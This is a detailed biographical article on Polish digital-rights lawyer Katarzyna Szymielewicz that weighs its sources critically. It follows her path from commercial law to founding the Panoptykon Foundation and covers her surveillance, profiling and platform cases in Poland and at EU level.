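# Katarzyna Szymielewicz: lawyer, co-founder of the Panoptykon Foundation and European digital-rights advocate

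## Legal training and commercial practice before 2009

Katarzyna Szymielewicz is a Polish lawyer and activist who co-founded the Panoptykon Foundation in 2009 and has led it as president. The foundation is a non-governmental organisation in Warsaw that monitors surveillance by the state and companies. From 2012 to 2020 she was also vice-president of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights organisations that campaigns on EU technology law.

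Szymielewicz entered digital-rights advocacy shortly before the EU began to rewrite its rules on personal data. The EU later wrote new rules for online platforms and AI, and she took part in all of these debates from the Panoptykon Foundation, which had seven staff in 2013. In its summary *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, Ashoka, an international network of social entrepreneurs, credits her and the foundation with winning a first-instance case against Meta and a surveillance case before the European Court of Human Rights.

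Most published accounts of Szymielewicz are hardly disinterested, including those from Ashoka, which elected her a fellow in 2015. Official website biographies, such as one from Poland's data protection authority (UODO) and *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), share phrases and read like text she supplied. The main sources for the years before 2009 are a longer Ashoka profile, written when she became a fellow, and an interview she gave in Warsaw in August 2013, which the American writer John Feffer published in *Challenging the Surveillance Society* (2014). They agree on the outline but differ on some telling details.

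### Digital rights, surveillance and profiling

Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment, as they apply to digital technology. Some people use the term more narrowly. Ashoka's profile *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* (2015) equates digital rights with free electronic communication and access to information, and distinguishes her from other European campaigners because she started from human rights as a whole. The broader definition suits her work better, since much of it concerns people who deal with a bank or a job centre and may never think they have a problem with the internet.

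The same profile defines surveillance as gathering and using data about people in order to influence or manage them. This covers a city's street cameras and an advertiser's record of the web pages someone has visited, and it does not require secrecy, a suspect or a spy agency. The definition also does not settle whether a given practice is wrong. Szymielewicz told Feffer that some surveillance can be justified or necessary, and that she objected to authorities who used data because it was the easiest thing to do. Because the definition is so wide, most of the argument has to be about whether a particular measure is necessary and proportionate, and she focused on that question.

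Her usual example in 2013 was telephone records. Polish law required telecom companies to keep data on whom each customer contacted, for how long and by what means for twelve months, in case the police wanted it. "We no longer wait for someone to become a suspect," she said. She was at least as worried about companies, which she thought had become better than governments at collecting data and predicting behaviour, and which people tended to trust.

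Profiling means using data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour, often to sort people into groups. Szymielewicz explained to Feffer that a company could conclude little from one person's browsing history. With records from millions of people, the company can find out which habits tend to go with which traits, then apply those patterns to someone who has never disclosed the trait. She cited research from Cambridge University on how much online history reveals, including religion, sexual orientation and IQ. An inference may be wrong and still have consequences for the individual. Ashoka cites banks and insurers that use online data to check what their clients have told them, and warns that predictive profiling can lead to exclusion and discrimination.

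She has since extended this concern to AI. In 2023 she told the European AI & Society Fund, a funder of civil-society work on AI, that she had no evidence of anyone in Poland using large language models for surveillance, but she thought it inevitable that police would use AI systems. She also pointed out in the *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon* that large language models could merge data on citizens from previously incompatible sources.

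### Law in Warsaw and the moot court

Szymielewicz grew up in a seaside town of about 7,000 people in north-west Poland and moved to the capital to study at the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Law and Administration. According to Ashoka, she chose law to gain "concrete" skills and be sure of earning a living. In the Feffer interview, she said her family had always assumed she would become an advocate in the professional sense, while she wanted to be one in the wider sense. None of her biographies gives a date for her law degree.

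Szymielewicz got her first job through a moot court competition, in which student teams argue an invented case before a panel of judges. Ashoka reports that an international law firm made her an offer after she won "the European Moot Court Competition". This name could refer to either of two contests on EU law. One is the European Law Moot Court Competition, which Romić, in *European Law Moot Court Competition*, describes as a bilingual contest in English and French, founded in 1988. The other, which the circumstantial evidence favours, is the Central and Eastern European Moot Court Competition (CEEMC).

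The CEEMC has close ties to Clifford Chance, the large international firm that Szymielewicz joined. Vilnius University's *Moot Court*, a news item on a later round, lists the firm as a partner of the British Law Centre in organising the contest, and the 2009 results (CEEMC, 2022) include a "Clifford Chance award" for the best written pleadings. The dates fit too, since the University of Warsaw first appears in the list of winners in CEEMC's *Past competitions*, which goes back to 1995, for the 2004 contest in Riga, a year before she started at the firm. Warsaw won again in 2009, but that was too late to be relevant, and the team consisted of four other students.

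So she probably belonged to the Riga team, but the list does not name the team's members, and the evidence for the firm's involvement comes from later years.

### Clifford Chance

Szymielewicz was an associate, a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner, at Clifford Chance from 2005 to 2009, and specialised in data protection and other regulatory matters. These details come from Privacy Conference 2018's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz*, Lambda Days' *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* and the speaker's note to her own talk, *Users' Privacy Is in Your Hands!* (2019). All three use the same words, so they amount to one statement, most likely hers. There is no particular reason to doubt it, and UODO also names the firm, though without years. None of these sources describes her work there or mentions a case, a client or any advice she gave.

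Data protection law sets out what organisations may do with information about people. Poland had joined the EU in 2004, and the main European text at the time was a 1995 directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in 2018. An associate in a commercial firm would mostly have met this law from the side of the companies that had to comply with it. That is useful experience for someone who later argued against such companies over the GDPR, and the conference biographies can be read as linking the two directly. Szymielewicz did not make that link when she described the job to Feffer, and she did not mention data protection. She said that she did not think the commercial interests involved were important, that the hours left her no time to think, and that she realised after only one year that this was the opposite of what she wanted to be.

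### A year in London

Szymielewicz asked the firm for a year's leave to take another degree in Britain. She did not mention that it would not be a law degree, and was sure her employer assumed it would be. By her account, she typed words such as "human rights" and "society" into a search engine, found development studies, and applied without knowing what it was. The field deals with poverty, economic change and political power, mostly in poorer countries. She studied at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS), part of the University of London, and discovered how left-wing it was only when she arrived.

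The firm, which needed her, then let her work from its London office during the course. Ashoka says she persuaded the firm to agree and worked full-time alongside full-time studies to pay her tuition. In the interview, the firm was keener on the arrangement than she was, and she did its work "after hours". Neither account gives the type of degree, but it was almost certainly a master's, since it was a one-year course with a dissertation, taken after a law degree.

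The reading affected her more than the subject did. She discovered Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote about how institutions govern people by watching and classifying them, and Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher who wrote about people whom the state denies the protection of the law. In her dissertation, she applied such ideas to current politics, arguing that politicians were using the language of human rights to exclude certain groups from it, through labels such as "terrorist" and "illegal alien". She compared how George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin did this.

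This is a more specific origin for her later work than Ashoka's account, in which the London course made her aware of poverty and the denial of basic rights in developing countries. It also better explains why she applied her existing legal skills to surveillance. She told Feffer that her path "came out of the theory of power", and that she had felt manoeuvred by her society into serving commercial interests.

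She also worked unpaid for a London NGO that year, and the experience put her off joining one. The organisation was large, she could not influence its direction, and she did not feel part of it, although its papers mentioned human rights.

### The return to Poland

She next planned to do development work in Mexico. Ashoka presents the plan as a wish to help solve the problems she had studied. Szymielewicz called it "just an escape" and said she went back to Warsaw to earn the money for the ticket. There, people kept asking why she wanted to go so far when there were enough problems at home.

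The Law and Justice party had won the Polish elections of autumn 2005. Lech Kaczyński became president that December, and his twin brother Jarosław was prime minister from July 2006 to November 2007. Their camp was in open conflict with the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews whether laws are constitutional. In May 2007 the Tribunal struck down much of a law on vetting people for past collaboration with the communist secret police.

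Szymielewicz, an opponent of the brothers, remembered them six years later as saying openly that the country needed neither the Tribunal nor a division of powers. Ashoka gives a milder account, in which the new president was undermining the rule of law and independent institutions such as the Tribunal. Szymielewicz told Feffer she had concluded that "Mexico was right here in Poland", and she stayed.

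Her own account makes 2006–07 the likely year in London, though no source dates her stay or her return. If she joined the firm in 2005 and had had enough after a year, she can hardly have started at SOAS before autumn 2006. If both Kaczyńskis were in power when she came back, she was in Warsaw by November 2007. Ashoka's profile, in which she returned at a change of government and found a new president, would fit an earlier date if taken literally. But that would leave no time for the year of practice, and the profile's dates are unreliable, since it gives 2000 as the year she joined EDRi, nine years before her foundation existed.

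Back in Warsaw, she agreed with the firm that she would do only its pro bono work for NGOs. By her account, the four years from 2005 to 2009 consisted of roughly one year of ordinary commercial practice, one year shared with a degree, and a final stretch with no commercial work. The conference biographies leave out the pro bono arrangement, so the dates suggest she was a commercial lawyer for longer than she was.

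One of the Warsaw office's cases for NGOs in this period concerned nine candidates whom the president had refused, without giving reasons, to appoint as judges. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a leading Polish human-rights organisation, brought in Clifford Chance and another firm, Salans, to represent them for free. The Human Rights House Foundation's *Refusal to appoint judges by the President* reports that four experienced lawyers and two young ones lodged about 80 complaints. It is unknown whether Szymielewicz was one of the two young lawyers. The case fits the concern about the rule of law that she gave as her reason for staying. So does her membership of the Polish section of the International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' human-rights organisation, though Personal Democracy Forum's *Katarzyna Szymielewicz* lists the membership without a date.

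### The CIA prisons

According to Ashoka, around the time of her return she "became involved in disclosing CIA prisons in Poland" and the cover-up that followed. No other source for this work has been found, which makes it the hardest claim to assess.

The prison's existence is well established. In 2002 and 2003, Poland hosted a secret CIA site at Stare Kiejkuty, a military intelligence training base. One of the prisoners, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, was tortured there. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Al-Nashiri v. Poland* summarises the judgment of 24 July 2014 in which the European Court of Human Rights confirmed Poland's role.

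Much of the evidence came from requests for official records. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the Open Society Justice Initiative, an international legal organisation, obtained flight logs showing that at least six CIA rendition flights, which secretly transferred prisoners, had landed in Poland in 2003. They published the logs in February 2010 in *Fresh Evidence Shows Polish Government, CIA Cooperation on Renditions*. That year the Helsinki Foundation also released border guard records of seven Gulfstream aircraft that had brought 20 people to Szymany airport.

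Both disclosures came after Szymielewicz had set up her own organisation, but Ashoka places her involvement before that and treats it as the moment she found her subject. If she contributed, it was presumably to an earlier stage, perhaps through her pro bono work. Ashoka does not explain what she did or for whom. In the 2013 interview, she discussed these years at length but mentioned the CIA flights only to praise a senator, Józef Pinior, for pressing the government about them. Her silence about any role of her own does not disprove the claim, since lawyers often help on a case without public credit, but a formative experience is an odd thing to leave out of an account of how her career changed. The safest reading is that she had a minor or confidential part in the work.

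In her interview with Feffer, Szymielewicz said that she had spent about a year doing pro bono work and talking to people in the field when the human-rights lawyer Adam Bodnar, later Poland's ombudsman and then its minister of justice, suggested that she found her own NGO. She at first called it a crazy idea, because she was a lawyer and had never managed anything. Ashoka's profile describes the decision as hers alone.

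## The Panoptykon Foundation and its main cases in Poland

Szymielewicz took up Bodnar's suggestion with three others: Małgorzata Szumańska, who had studied law and sociology in Warsaw; Piotr Drobek, who specialised in data protection; and Krystian Legierski, a lawyer and gay-rights activist. The foundation entered the Polish court register on 17 April 2009, according to Compabase's registry-data page *Fundacja Panoptykon*.

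Only two of the four founders seem to have done the early work. EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2017), which the foundation wrote about itself, describes Szymielewicz and Szumańska running the foundation unpaid and after hours for a year before the first project grants arrived. Ashoka credits Szymielewicz with establishing the foundation and omits Szumańska, which is unfair to a co-founder who later became its vice-president.

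The foundation's name comes from the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 18th century. Its cells form a ring around a guard tower, and since the inmates never know when the guard is looking, they have to behave as if he always is. The foundation's *What is Panoptykon* calls the name ironic and cites Foucault, who saw the prison as a metaphor for life under constant surveillance. Szymielewicz had discovered Foucault in London a few years earlier, so the name may well have been her idea.

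The founders objected to treating new technology as a cure-all and thought nobody in Poland was pointing out how much easier it made surveillance. In 2017 the foundation claimed that Poland had had no public debate on surveillance before the foundation existed. This is hard to accept as stated, because Poland had had a data protection authority since the 1990s and had argued for years about the files of the communist secret police. More plausibly, no other Polish organisation specialised in what the state and companies were doing with people's data.

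The foundation's first campaign was about Warsaw's public transport card. UODO credits it with publicising the collection of cardholders' personal data. The issue was typical of the foundation's later work, because most passengers would not think of a transport authority as watching them.

### People, money and methods

Szymielewicz is president and director of advocacy and strategy. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *Our team*, she oversees the foundation's direction, coordinates its advocacy on technology companies in Poland and the EU, and hosts its podcast. Anna Obem, the managing director, runs the organisation and its finances. Wojciech Klicki monitors Polish legislation and leads court cases about the police and secret services, while Dorota Głowacka works on precedent-setting litigation and the regulation of large platforms. An undated speaker biography that appears to be older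 also lists fundraising and supervising the legal team among Szymielewicz's duties, so she probably handed over some of this work as the staff grew.

The foundation relies on grants and donations. One funder is the Sigrid Rausing Trust, a grant-making foundation in London, which describes the organisation's work in its *Grantee profile*. The foundation also asks Polish taxpayers to assign it the 1.5% of their income tax that they can give to a public-benefit organisation. It is unclear how much each source brings in. Szymielewicz told the European AI & Society Fund in 2023 that campaigners had far fewer resources than the industry. She wanted funders to help groups coordinate and to pay for academics and former industry staff whom small organisations could not afford.

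Much of the foundation's daily work is reading draft laws and proposing changes to them. It also relies on Poland's freedom-of-information law, under which anyone can ask a public body for information without giving a reason and can challenge a refusal in the administrative courts. It takes on strategic litigation, meaning cases chosen to change law or practice for people beyond the parties, and supplies journalists with research. For schools, it produced a "Digital Toolkit" of lesson plans on subjects such as online tracking and cyberbullying. The pilot had 12 lesson plans, and the foundation trained 80 teachers and reached about 300 pupils.

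By the time Szymielewicz became an Ashoka Fellow in 2015, the foundation had filed 520 requests for public information and had proposed 160 legal amendments in three years. Ashoka also counts more than 1,000 media appearances and over 150 debates, seminars and similar meetings. These figures do not show how many requests produced an answer or how many amendments became law. The foundation's work on job centres is better evidence of its effect.

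### Scoring the unemployed

In 2014 Poland began sorting registered unemployed people into three groups, which the law called profiles. A job-centre clerk asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers into a computer. The system gave points for the answers and for details such as age, sex, education and disability. The total was supposed to reflect how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work.

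The first profile was for people expected to need little help, the second for those who might benefit from training or subsidised work, and the third for those the system rated as hardest to place. The profile limited what the job centre could offer. People in the third profile could get few of the ordinary forms of support, so a scheme intended to target help could withhold it from people who badly needed it.

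The labour ministry reasonably wanted a common questionnaire, since job centres had limited money and too few advisers, and it could make decisions more consistent than relying on each clerk's impression. The ministry did not want to publish the scoring rules because it thought people who knew them would adjust their answers. This worry had some basis, since some questions were about motivation, but secrecy also prevented people from finding out which answer had put them in the third profile, or whether the placement rested on a mistake. The foundation requested the rules, went to court over the refusal and won.

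Szymielewicz wrote the foundation's 2015 study of the scheme with two researchers, Jędrzej Niklas and Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska. It found that clerks, who were allowed to change the computer's choice, did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The study suggested reasons including lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a superior. If these reasons, rather than agreement with the computer, explain the low figure, a tool that was officially there to assist clerks was making the decision in practice.

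Bodnar, by then ombudsman, challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the Tribunal ruled that Parliament had to specify in a statute what data job centres could collect for profiling, whereas the law had left this to the minister. The judges did not declare profiling itself unconstitutional, so the government could have amended the law, but it abolished the scheme in 2019 instead.

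Ashoka says that Szymielewicz and the foundation "helped make obsolete" the profiling system. "Helped" is accurate, because the ombudsman brought the decisive case after the foundation had already supplied much of the evidence and public criticism. Szymielewicz co-wrote the study, so she has a stronger claim to personal credit here than in most of the foundation's work.

### Explaining a credit decision

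The foundation also wanted people to have a right to know why a bank gave them a particular score. Since May 2019, Polish banking law has required banks and other authorised lenders to give a written explanation of their credit assessment to any applicant who asks for one. The explanation must cover the factors that affected the assessment, including the applicant's personal data.

Suppose a nurse applies for a car loan and the bank turns her down. She asks why and learns that the main factors were her short time in her current job, her credit card limit and a late repayment in a credit bureau's records. The first two are true, and she can wait or reduce the limit. The late repayment belongs to someone else with a similar name. Because the bank explained its decision, she can have the record corrected and apply again.

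The law does not require the bank to lend to her, and the bank can explain the factors without revealing its full scoring formula. Lenders usually object to wider disclosure because their models are trade secrets and applicants could learn to game them. A list of relevant factors is a sensible compromise, though its value depends on how specific the bank is, and the nurse would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "your credit history".

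The Polish banking rule matters because the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions mainly cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A bank might try to avoid those safeguards by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation. Under the Polish rule, the applicant can ask for an explanation regardless of whether a person or a machine made the assessment.

Ashoka writes that Szymielewicz "coordinated the introduction" of the law. This probably refers to advocacy, since she was neither a minister nor a member of parliament, and the change was part of a government package that adapted more than 160 Polish statutes to the GDPR. The wording overstates how much control a campaigner could have had over the result. It is still plausible that she and her colleagues secured this particular provision, because it went further than the GDPR clearly required and banks had little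 reason to request it.

### The Strasbourg judgment on secret surveillance

The foundation's longest-running concern has been the power of the police and secret services. In 2016 Parliament amended the surveillance rules, officially to carry out a 2014 Constitutional Tribunal judgment, and also passed an Anti-Terrorism Act. Civil-society groups complained that the changes expanded the powers the Tribunal had wanted to restrain.

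Szymielewicz was an applicant in the case that followed, *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, where she is one of the "Others" in the title. The foundation's statement on the judgment, Panoptykon Foundation (2024), lists her and Klicki alongside Dominika Bychawska-Siniarska and Barbara Grabowska-Moroz of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the advocate Mikołaj Pietrzak. These five match the description of the applicants in the European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024). Małgorzata Mączka-Pacholak, an advocate at Pietrzak's firm, represented her and the other applicants.

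In 2017 the five complained to the prime minister and the heads of the services. They thought their work made them likely targets, and they objected that the services never had to tell people about surveillance, even after it had ended. The authorities replied that they used the powers the law gave them and that their methods were confidential. The five then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which received the two applications in September 2017 and February 2018, held a hearing in September 2022 and gave judgment on 28 May 2024.

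None of the applicants could show that anyone had spied on them, but the court accepted the case because almost any phone or internet user could come under surveillance without finding out, and Polish law offered no effective way to challenge it. Requiring proof would have made the law impossible to contest, so the judges examined the legislation itself and did not decide whether the services had ever listened to Szymielewicz.

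All seven judges, including the Polish one, found three violations of the right to private life. The first concerned "operational control", the Polish legal term for secret surveillance such as wiretapping. The court accepted that the measures served legitimate aims, including preventing crime and protecting national security, and that a judge normally had to authorise them. But the law did not require that judge to confirm a reasonable suspicion against the person. It was also too vague about whom the services could target and for what, gave lawyers' confidential communications too little protection, and did not require that people be told afterwards, even when telling them could no longer harm an investigation.

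The foundation attributed the weakness of judicial control to the rules for refusing requests. A judge who refused had to give written reasons, and the service could appeal, whereas approval was a formality. UODO has also complained that courts approve requests without giving reasons. Courts approved about 99% of requests. Only 1,308 of the 9,781 wiretaps the police used in 2022, or 13%, produced evidence for criminal proceedings. This makes it harder to believe that the approval rate was high because the police submitted only strong requests, rather than because judges were careless.

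The second violation was the compulsory storage of communications data, which Szymielewicz had been criticising since at least 2013. It covered internet as well as phone communications, including those of people with no link to any crime. The services could access the data at any time, without involving the company storing it, and use it for any of their statutory tasks. A court could review this afterwards, but the judges considered that insufficient. In their view, if the blanket retention was unlawful, so was access to the data.

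The third concerned the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allowed the head of the Internal Security Agency (ABW) to order three months of surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism without independent approval. Poles were also affected, because the agency could overhear anyone who had been in contact with a suspect. The officials who supervised these orders belonged to the government or the prosecution service, and when the court examined the case, the prosecutor general was also the justice minister.

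The applicants wanted a change in the law and asked for no damages. The court awarded three of them a little over €3,100 in total for costs. The governing coalition had already promised to change the law, but was slow to do so. In 2024 Szymielewicz was still complaining that the new government had changed nothing, as reflected in Henning's headline, *No change has happened, absolutely none*.

Poland has since changed part of the law. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, completed work on an act to strengthen court supervision of operational control. *Sądy zyskają większą kontrolę nad podsłuchami służb* (Łozińska, 2026) reports that courts will receive more information about surveillance, the prosecutor general must publish the number of people affected each year, and the services must destroy material by fixed deadlines. President Karol Nawrocki signed the act on 25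 September, according to *Kolejne ustawy na biurku prezydenta. Nawrocki zdecydował* (Lemaniak, 2026).

These changes at least partly address the first violation. The new act covers operational control, so it probably did not end the blanket retention of communications data, which falls under separate rules. The right to learn about past surveillance was also still in dispute that November. CEO Magazyn Polska's *Prezes UODO* (2026) describes a court case in which the head of the data protection authority was contesting refusals by the police, ABW and the anti-corruption bureau to tell people whether they had been under surveillance. Those refusals may date from before the new act.

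Other proposals would instead expand the intelligence services' access to data. In August, Łozińska (2026) reported in *Służby chcą szerszego dostępu do danych. Są ryzyka?* on a plan to let the heads of civilian and military intelligence obtain information from international telecommunications traffic. More than two years after the judgment, Szymielewicz and her fellow applicants had won the legal argument but secured only some of the reform they wanted.

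### The drug-policy charity and Meta

The foundation's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, concerned control over speech more than surveillance. The claimant was the Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative, known by its Polish initials SIN. The charity practises harm reduction, which means giving people who use drugs information that makes overdose and other injuries less likely, without requiring them to stop first. It lost its main way of reaching these people when Facebook removed its pages and groups in 2018 and one of its Instagram accounts disappeared in early 2019.

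Facebook treated the material as a breach of its rules on drugs. A platform has good reason to remove posts that sell or promote drugs, and Meta could also argue that users accept its rules when they open an account. SIN replied that it was trying to prevent harm, and that the company had neither properly explained what was wrong nor given it a fair chance to appeal. An organisation whose entire subject is drugs cannot tell from a general warning which post to change.

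SIN sued in Warsaw in May 2019 with the foundation's support. No EU law then gave users detailed rights against such removals, so the lawyers relied on the Polish civil code's protection of "personal rights", such as a person's or organisation's good name. They argued that a platform of Facebook's size could harm these rights by excluding someone arbitrarily. Within weeks the court issued an interim order barring the company from removing more of SIN's pages while the case continued.

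The main case took almost five years. In March 2024 the Warsaw District Court ruled in favour of SIN, the party that sued. Ashoka calls the case a "censorship case", which is the campaigners' term. Głowacka was the foundation's specialist in this kind of litigation. Szymielewicz mainly led the organisation that chose the case and kept supporting it, and she has less personal claim to this result than to the Strasbourg judgment.

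The win may not be final. Ashoka's summary, which covers her work up to 2025, still describes it as a first-instance victory, and it is unclear whether an appeal court had upheld it by late 2026. Even a final judgment would not formally bind Polish courts in later cases, though other users could cite its reasoning.

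## European Digital Rights and her work on EU law

Szymielewicz had spent about seven years as vice-president of EDRi when SIN sued Facebook in 2019. SIN had little EU law to rely on, and EDRi campaigned to change that law. Szymielewicz also worked on European law from Warsaw as head of Panoptykon, and accounts of her career seldom separate the two roles.

### EDRi and the vice-presidency

Civil-rights groups founded EDRi in June 2002 because they saw that European policy-making was becoming more important for the internet. It is a non-profit association under Belgian law whose members are organisations. Its *Annual Report 2012* (2014) lists 32 members in 20 countries and a Brussels office with an executive director, Joe McNamee, and two advocacy managers. By 2019 it had 42 members, according to its *Annual Report 2019* (2020).

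EDRi's statutes, the *Acte constitutif* (2014), set the rules for most of her term. Each member organisation had one vote in the general assembly, which elected the board and chose one of the board members as president. The board chose its vice-president and treasurer. The vice-president chaired meetings when the president could not, and any act that bound the association needed the signatures of two board members, at least one of them the president or vice-president. The board also approved the budget and yearly strategy and supervised the executive director.

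This was a governing post, and the statutes left day-to-day lobbying to the director and staff. Szymielewicz shared responsibility for EDRi's direction, but EDRi's positions in these years are weak evidence of what she personally argued or achieved.

Szymielewicz joined European Digital Rights (EDRi) through Panoptykon, which the network's assembly in Barcelona admitted on 30 October 2010 (EDRi, 2010). Ashoka dates her arrival to 2000, probably a slip for 2010, since EDRi did not exist until 2002. EDRi's *board* (2012) lists her as one of three board members in May 2012, and the annual report for that year gives her title.

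Sources disagree on when her term ended. The Women in Tech Summit's 2023 biography gives 2019, while UODO, the EDPS and the European AI & Society Fund give 2020. EDRi (2019) reported that its members elected a new president and three new board members in April 2019, which might explain the earlier date. But at least one new member also joined the board in 2020. By August 2021, EDRi's *Board* page named Thomas Lohninger of the Austrian group epicenter.works as vice-president and no longer listed her.

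None of these records gives the day she left. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, still listed her as vice-president alongside her essay on two laws that the European Commission proposed in December 2020. That biography may have been out of date, and 2020 is the better-supported year for her departure. She seems to have kept a looser connection with EDRi afterwards, since the same summit's 2024 biography lists her as an adviser to its Brussels office.

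### The campaign against ACTA

Her first year on the board was the year of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights. The EU, the United States, Japan and eight other governments had negotiated it largely in secret between 2008 and 2010. Much of it dealt with fake goods, providing for border seizures, damages and criminal penalties for commercial-scale piracy.

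The trouble came from ACTA's section on the internet, which would have required governments to promote cooperation between businesses against online infringement. It would also have allowed them to let authorities order an internet provider to identify a customer accused of infringement. The Commission insisted that ACTA would not change EU law. Opponents expected "cooperation" to mean that the music and film industries would pressure providers to police their customers without a court. The text was vague enough to make this fear reasonable, though some protesters were attacking a plan to disconnect repeat infringers that the negotiators had already dropped.

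Poland signed the treaty on 26 January 2012, along with the EU and most of its members. Protests had begun there several days earlier, and tens of thousands of people, many of them very young, went on to demonstrate in freezing weather. On 3 February the prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification and admitted that the government had not consulted properly. Two weeks later he said he had been wrong to support it.

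By then the protests had spread across Europe. EDRi-gram (2012), the network's newsletter, covered the demonstrations of 11 February and reported four days later that the Commission was already discussing a partial retreat. On 4 July the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, so the EU did not join it.

EDRi helped defeat ACTA by supplying briefings and fact sheets that people used at protests in more than 200 cities, and by speaking at a hearing of the Parliament's civil liberties committee. But it overstated its role when it wrote in its annual report, "We stopped ACTA." Its three staff in Brussels did not bring out the Polish crowds, and without those crowds the Parliament, which had usually favoured stronger copyright enforcement, would probably have consented to the agreement.

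Szymielewicz's own role in ACTA's defeat is less clear. The conference re:publica (2014) lists ACTA among several campaigns in which she was active, but doesn't describe what she did. Ashoka credits the protests with the treaty's defeat in a passage about her influence on European law, so a reader could easily credit her with the victory. She was one of many campaigners, though unusually well placed, since she ran a group in the country where the protests took off and sat on the board of the network that informed them.

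### The layers of a digital profile

In January 2012, as the Polish protests were growing, the Commission proposed the data protection reform that became the GDPR. EDRi drafted amendments and ran a website that guided readers through the proposal, partly to counter industry lobbying. Szymielewicz took part in the political process, and David Bernet filmed her for his documentary *Democracy* (2016), which follows the law through Parliament. The film is better evidence of her involvement than most of her biographies, because an outsider chose to include her.

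Once the GDPR was in force, she tried to explain what it was supposed to control. She told the Mozilla Foundation's Internet Health Report that people kept asking her what was wrong with companies using data that users had chosen to publish. She answered that users had chosen to publish very little of it. She divided a person's digital profile into layers, which she described most fully in Quartz's *Your digital identity has three layers, and you can only protect one*.

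The outer layer is what people knowingly provide, such as posts, likes, search queries and uploaded photos. The middle layer is what companies observe, such as where a phone is, which other phones are in the same place overnight, how long someone reads an article and how fast they type. The bottom layer is what algorithms infer when they compare all this with other people's data.

One of her examples was a parent who posts photos of a newborn and then gets advertisements for nappies. Suppose a woman shares two such photos with friends. She controls those and can delete them. Her phone also records that she has started using it at three in the morning and has stopped travelling to her office, which she didn't choose to tell anyone. The advertising system has data showing the same pattern in many new parents, so it puts her in that group. It might also infer that her income has fallen, or that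 she is short of sleep and easier to persuade. Deleting the photos would not remove those inferences, and if she is an aunt staying with her sister to help, she has no obvious way to correct them.

Szymielewicz was more worried about a bank, an employer or a border officer relying on guesses about people than about the same kind of guess being used for nappy advertisements, which do little harm. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla explains what does AI know about me* uses her layers to introduce algorithms that help decide on mortgages and insurance. A company can be right about most people and lose nothing by being wrong about one applicant, so it has little incentive to fix the mistake.

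The Quartz essay overstates the case in places. It describes algorithms, "not people", as making the binding decisions at banks and public offices, but staff were still involved in many of those decisions, including, at least formally, those in Poland's job centres. It also describes a Chinese system that ranks every citizen, whereas China had separate blacklists and local trials, with no single national score. Its account of the profile's layers is more convincing, because it shows why a right to control what one "shares" leaves most of the profile outside that person's control.

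As a remedy, she proposed that companies show people their profiles, ask them what they want instead of guessing, and respect the answer. She thought this could make targeted advertising fairer and more relevant, and that some firms would compete on trust. The GDPR already gave people a right to see personal data that companies had generated about them, but she complained that companies withheld their behavioural observations and the output of their algorithms. She expected this to change once complaints led to fines.

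### The case against IAB Europe

Panoptykon filed such a complaint against Google in January 2019, alleging that it had not given users proper access to data about them. At the same time, the foundation filed a complaint against IAB Europe, a Brussels association of online advertising companies, and that one went much further.

Many websites sell advertising space by auction while the page is loading. The site sends a description of the visitor to potentially hundreds of companies, which bid to show that person an advertisement. IAB Europe had written the rules for many of the consent pop-ups that were meant to make this lawful. When a visitor clicks "accept" or "reject", the pop-up stores the choices as a string of characters, which then goes to the companies involved. The complainants argued that nobody could give informed consent to so many recipients, and that no one could control the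 data once it had been sent.

The Belgian data protection authority took the lead because IAB Europe is based in Brussels. The complainants came from several countries and included the Irish privacy campaigner Johnny Ryan and the Dutch group Bits of Freedom. Ryan's organisation, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, coordinated them. Szymielewicz has since taken a post there.

On 2 February 2022 the authority ruled that the consent system broke the GDPR. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to present a plan to fix it. IAB Europe replied that it only set a standard and did not hold the data or decide what advertisers did with it. It argued that it therefore could not be a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. It also pointed out that the authority had not banned the system. It appealed to the Market Court, a section of the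 Brussels Court of Appeal.

The Market Court referred the main legal questions to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 March 2024 that the string of characters is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also ruled that IAB Europe can be jointly responsible for recording people's choices, because it imposes the rules for doing so, but is not automatically responsible for what advertisers do next.

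On 14 May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed most of its substance and upheld the fine. It rejected the finding that IAB Europe was also jointly responsible for the auctions. IAB Europe welcomed that part of the judgment and said the judgment concerned a version of its system that it had since revised.

Ashoka describes this work as "successfully challenging behavioral advertising ecosystem before Belgian courts and regulators". "Helped to challenge" would be fairer, since Szymielewicz's foundation was one of several complainants in a case that others led. The complainants established that an industry body can be liable for the consent rules it writes. This is valuable because companies had been able to point to a standard that nobody was responsible for. But the complainants did not stop the auctions, the fine was trivial for an industry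 of this size, and websites still use a version of the same pop-ups.

### Rules for large platforms

Complaints under the GDPR deal with one practice at a time and can take six years. The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the Commission proposed in December 2020, offered a chance to change how the largest companies operate. Both became law in 2022. The DSA covers platforms' duties to users and society, while the DMA limits the market power of "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them.

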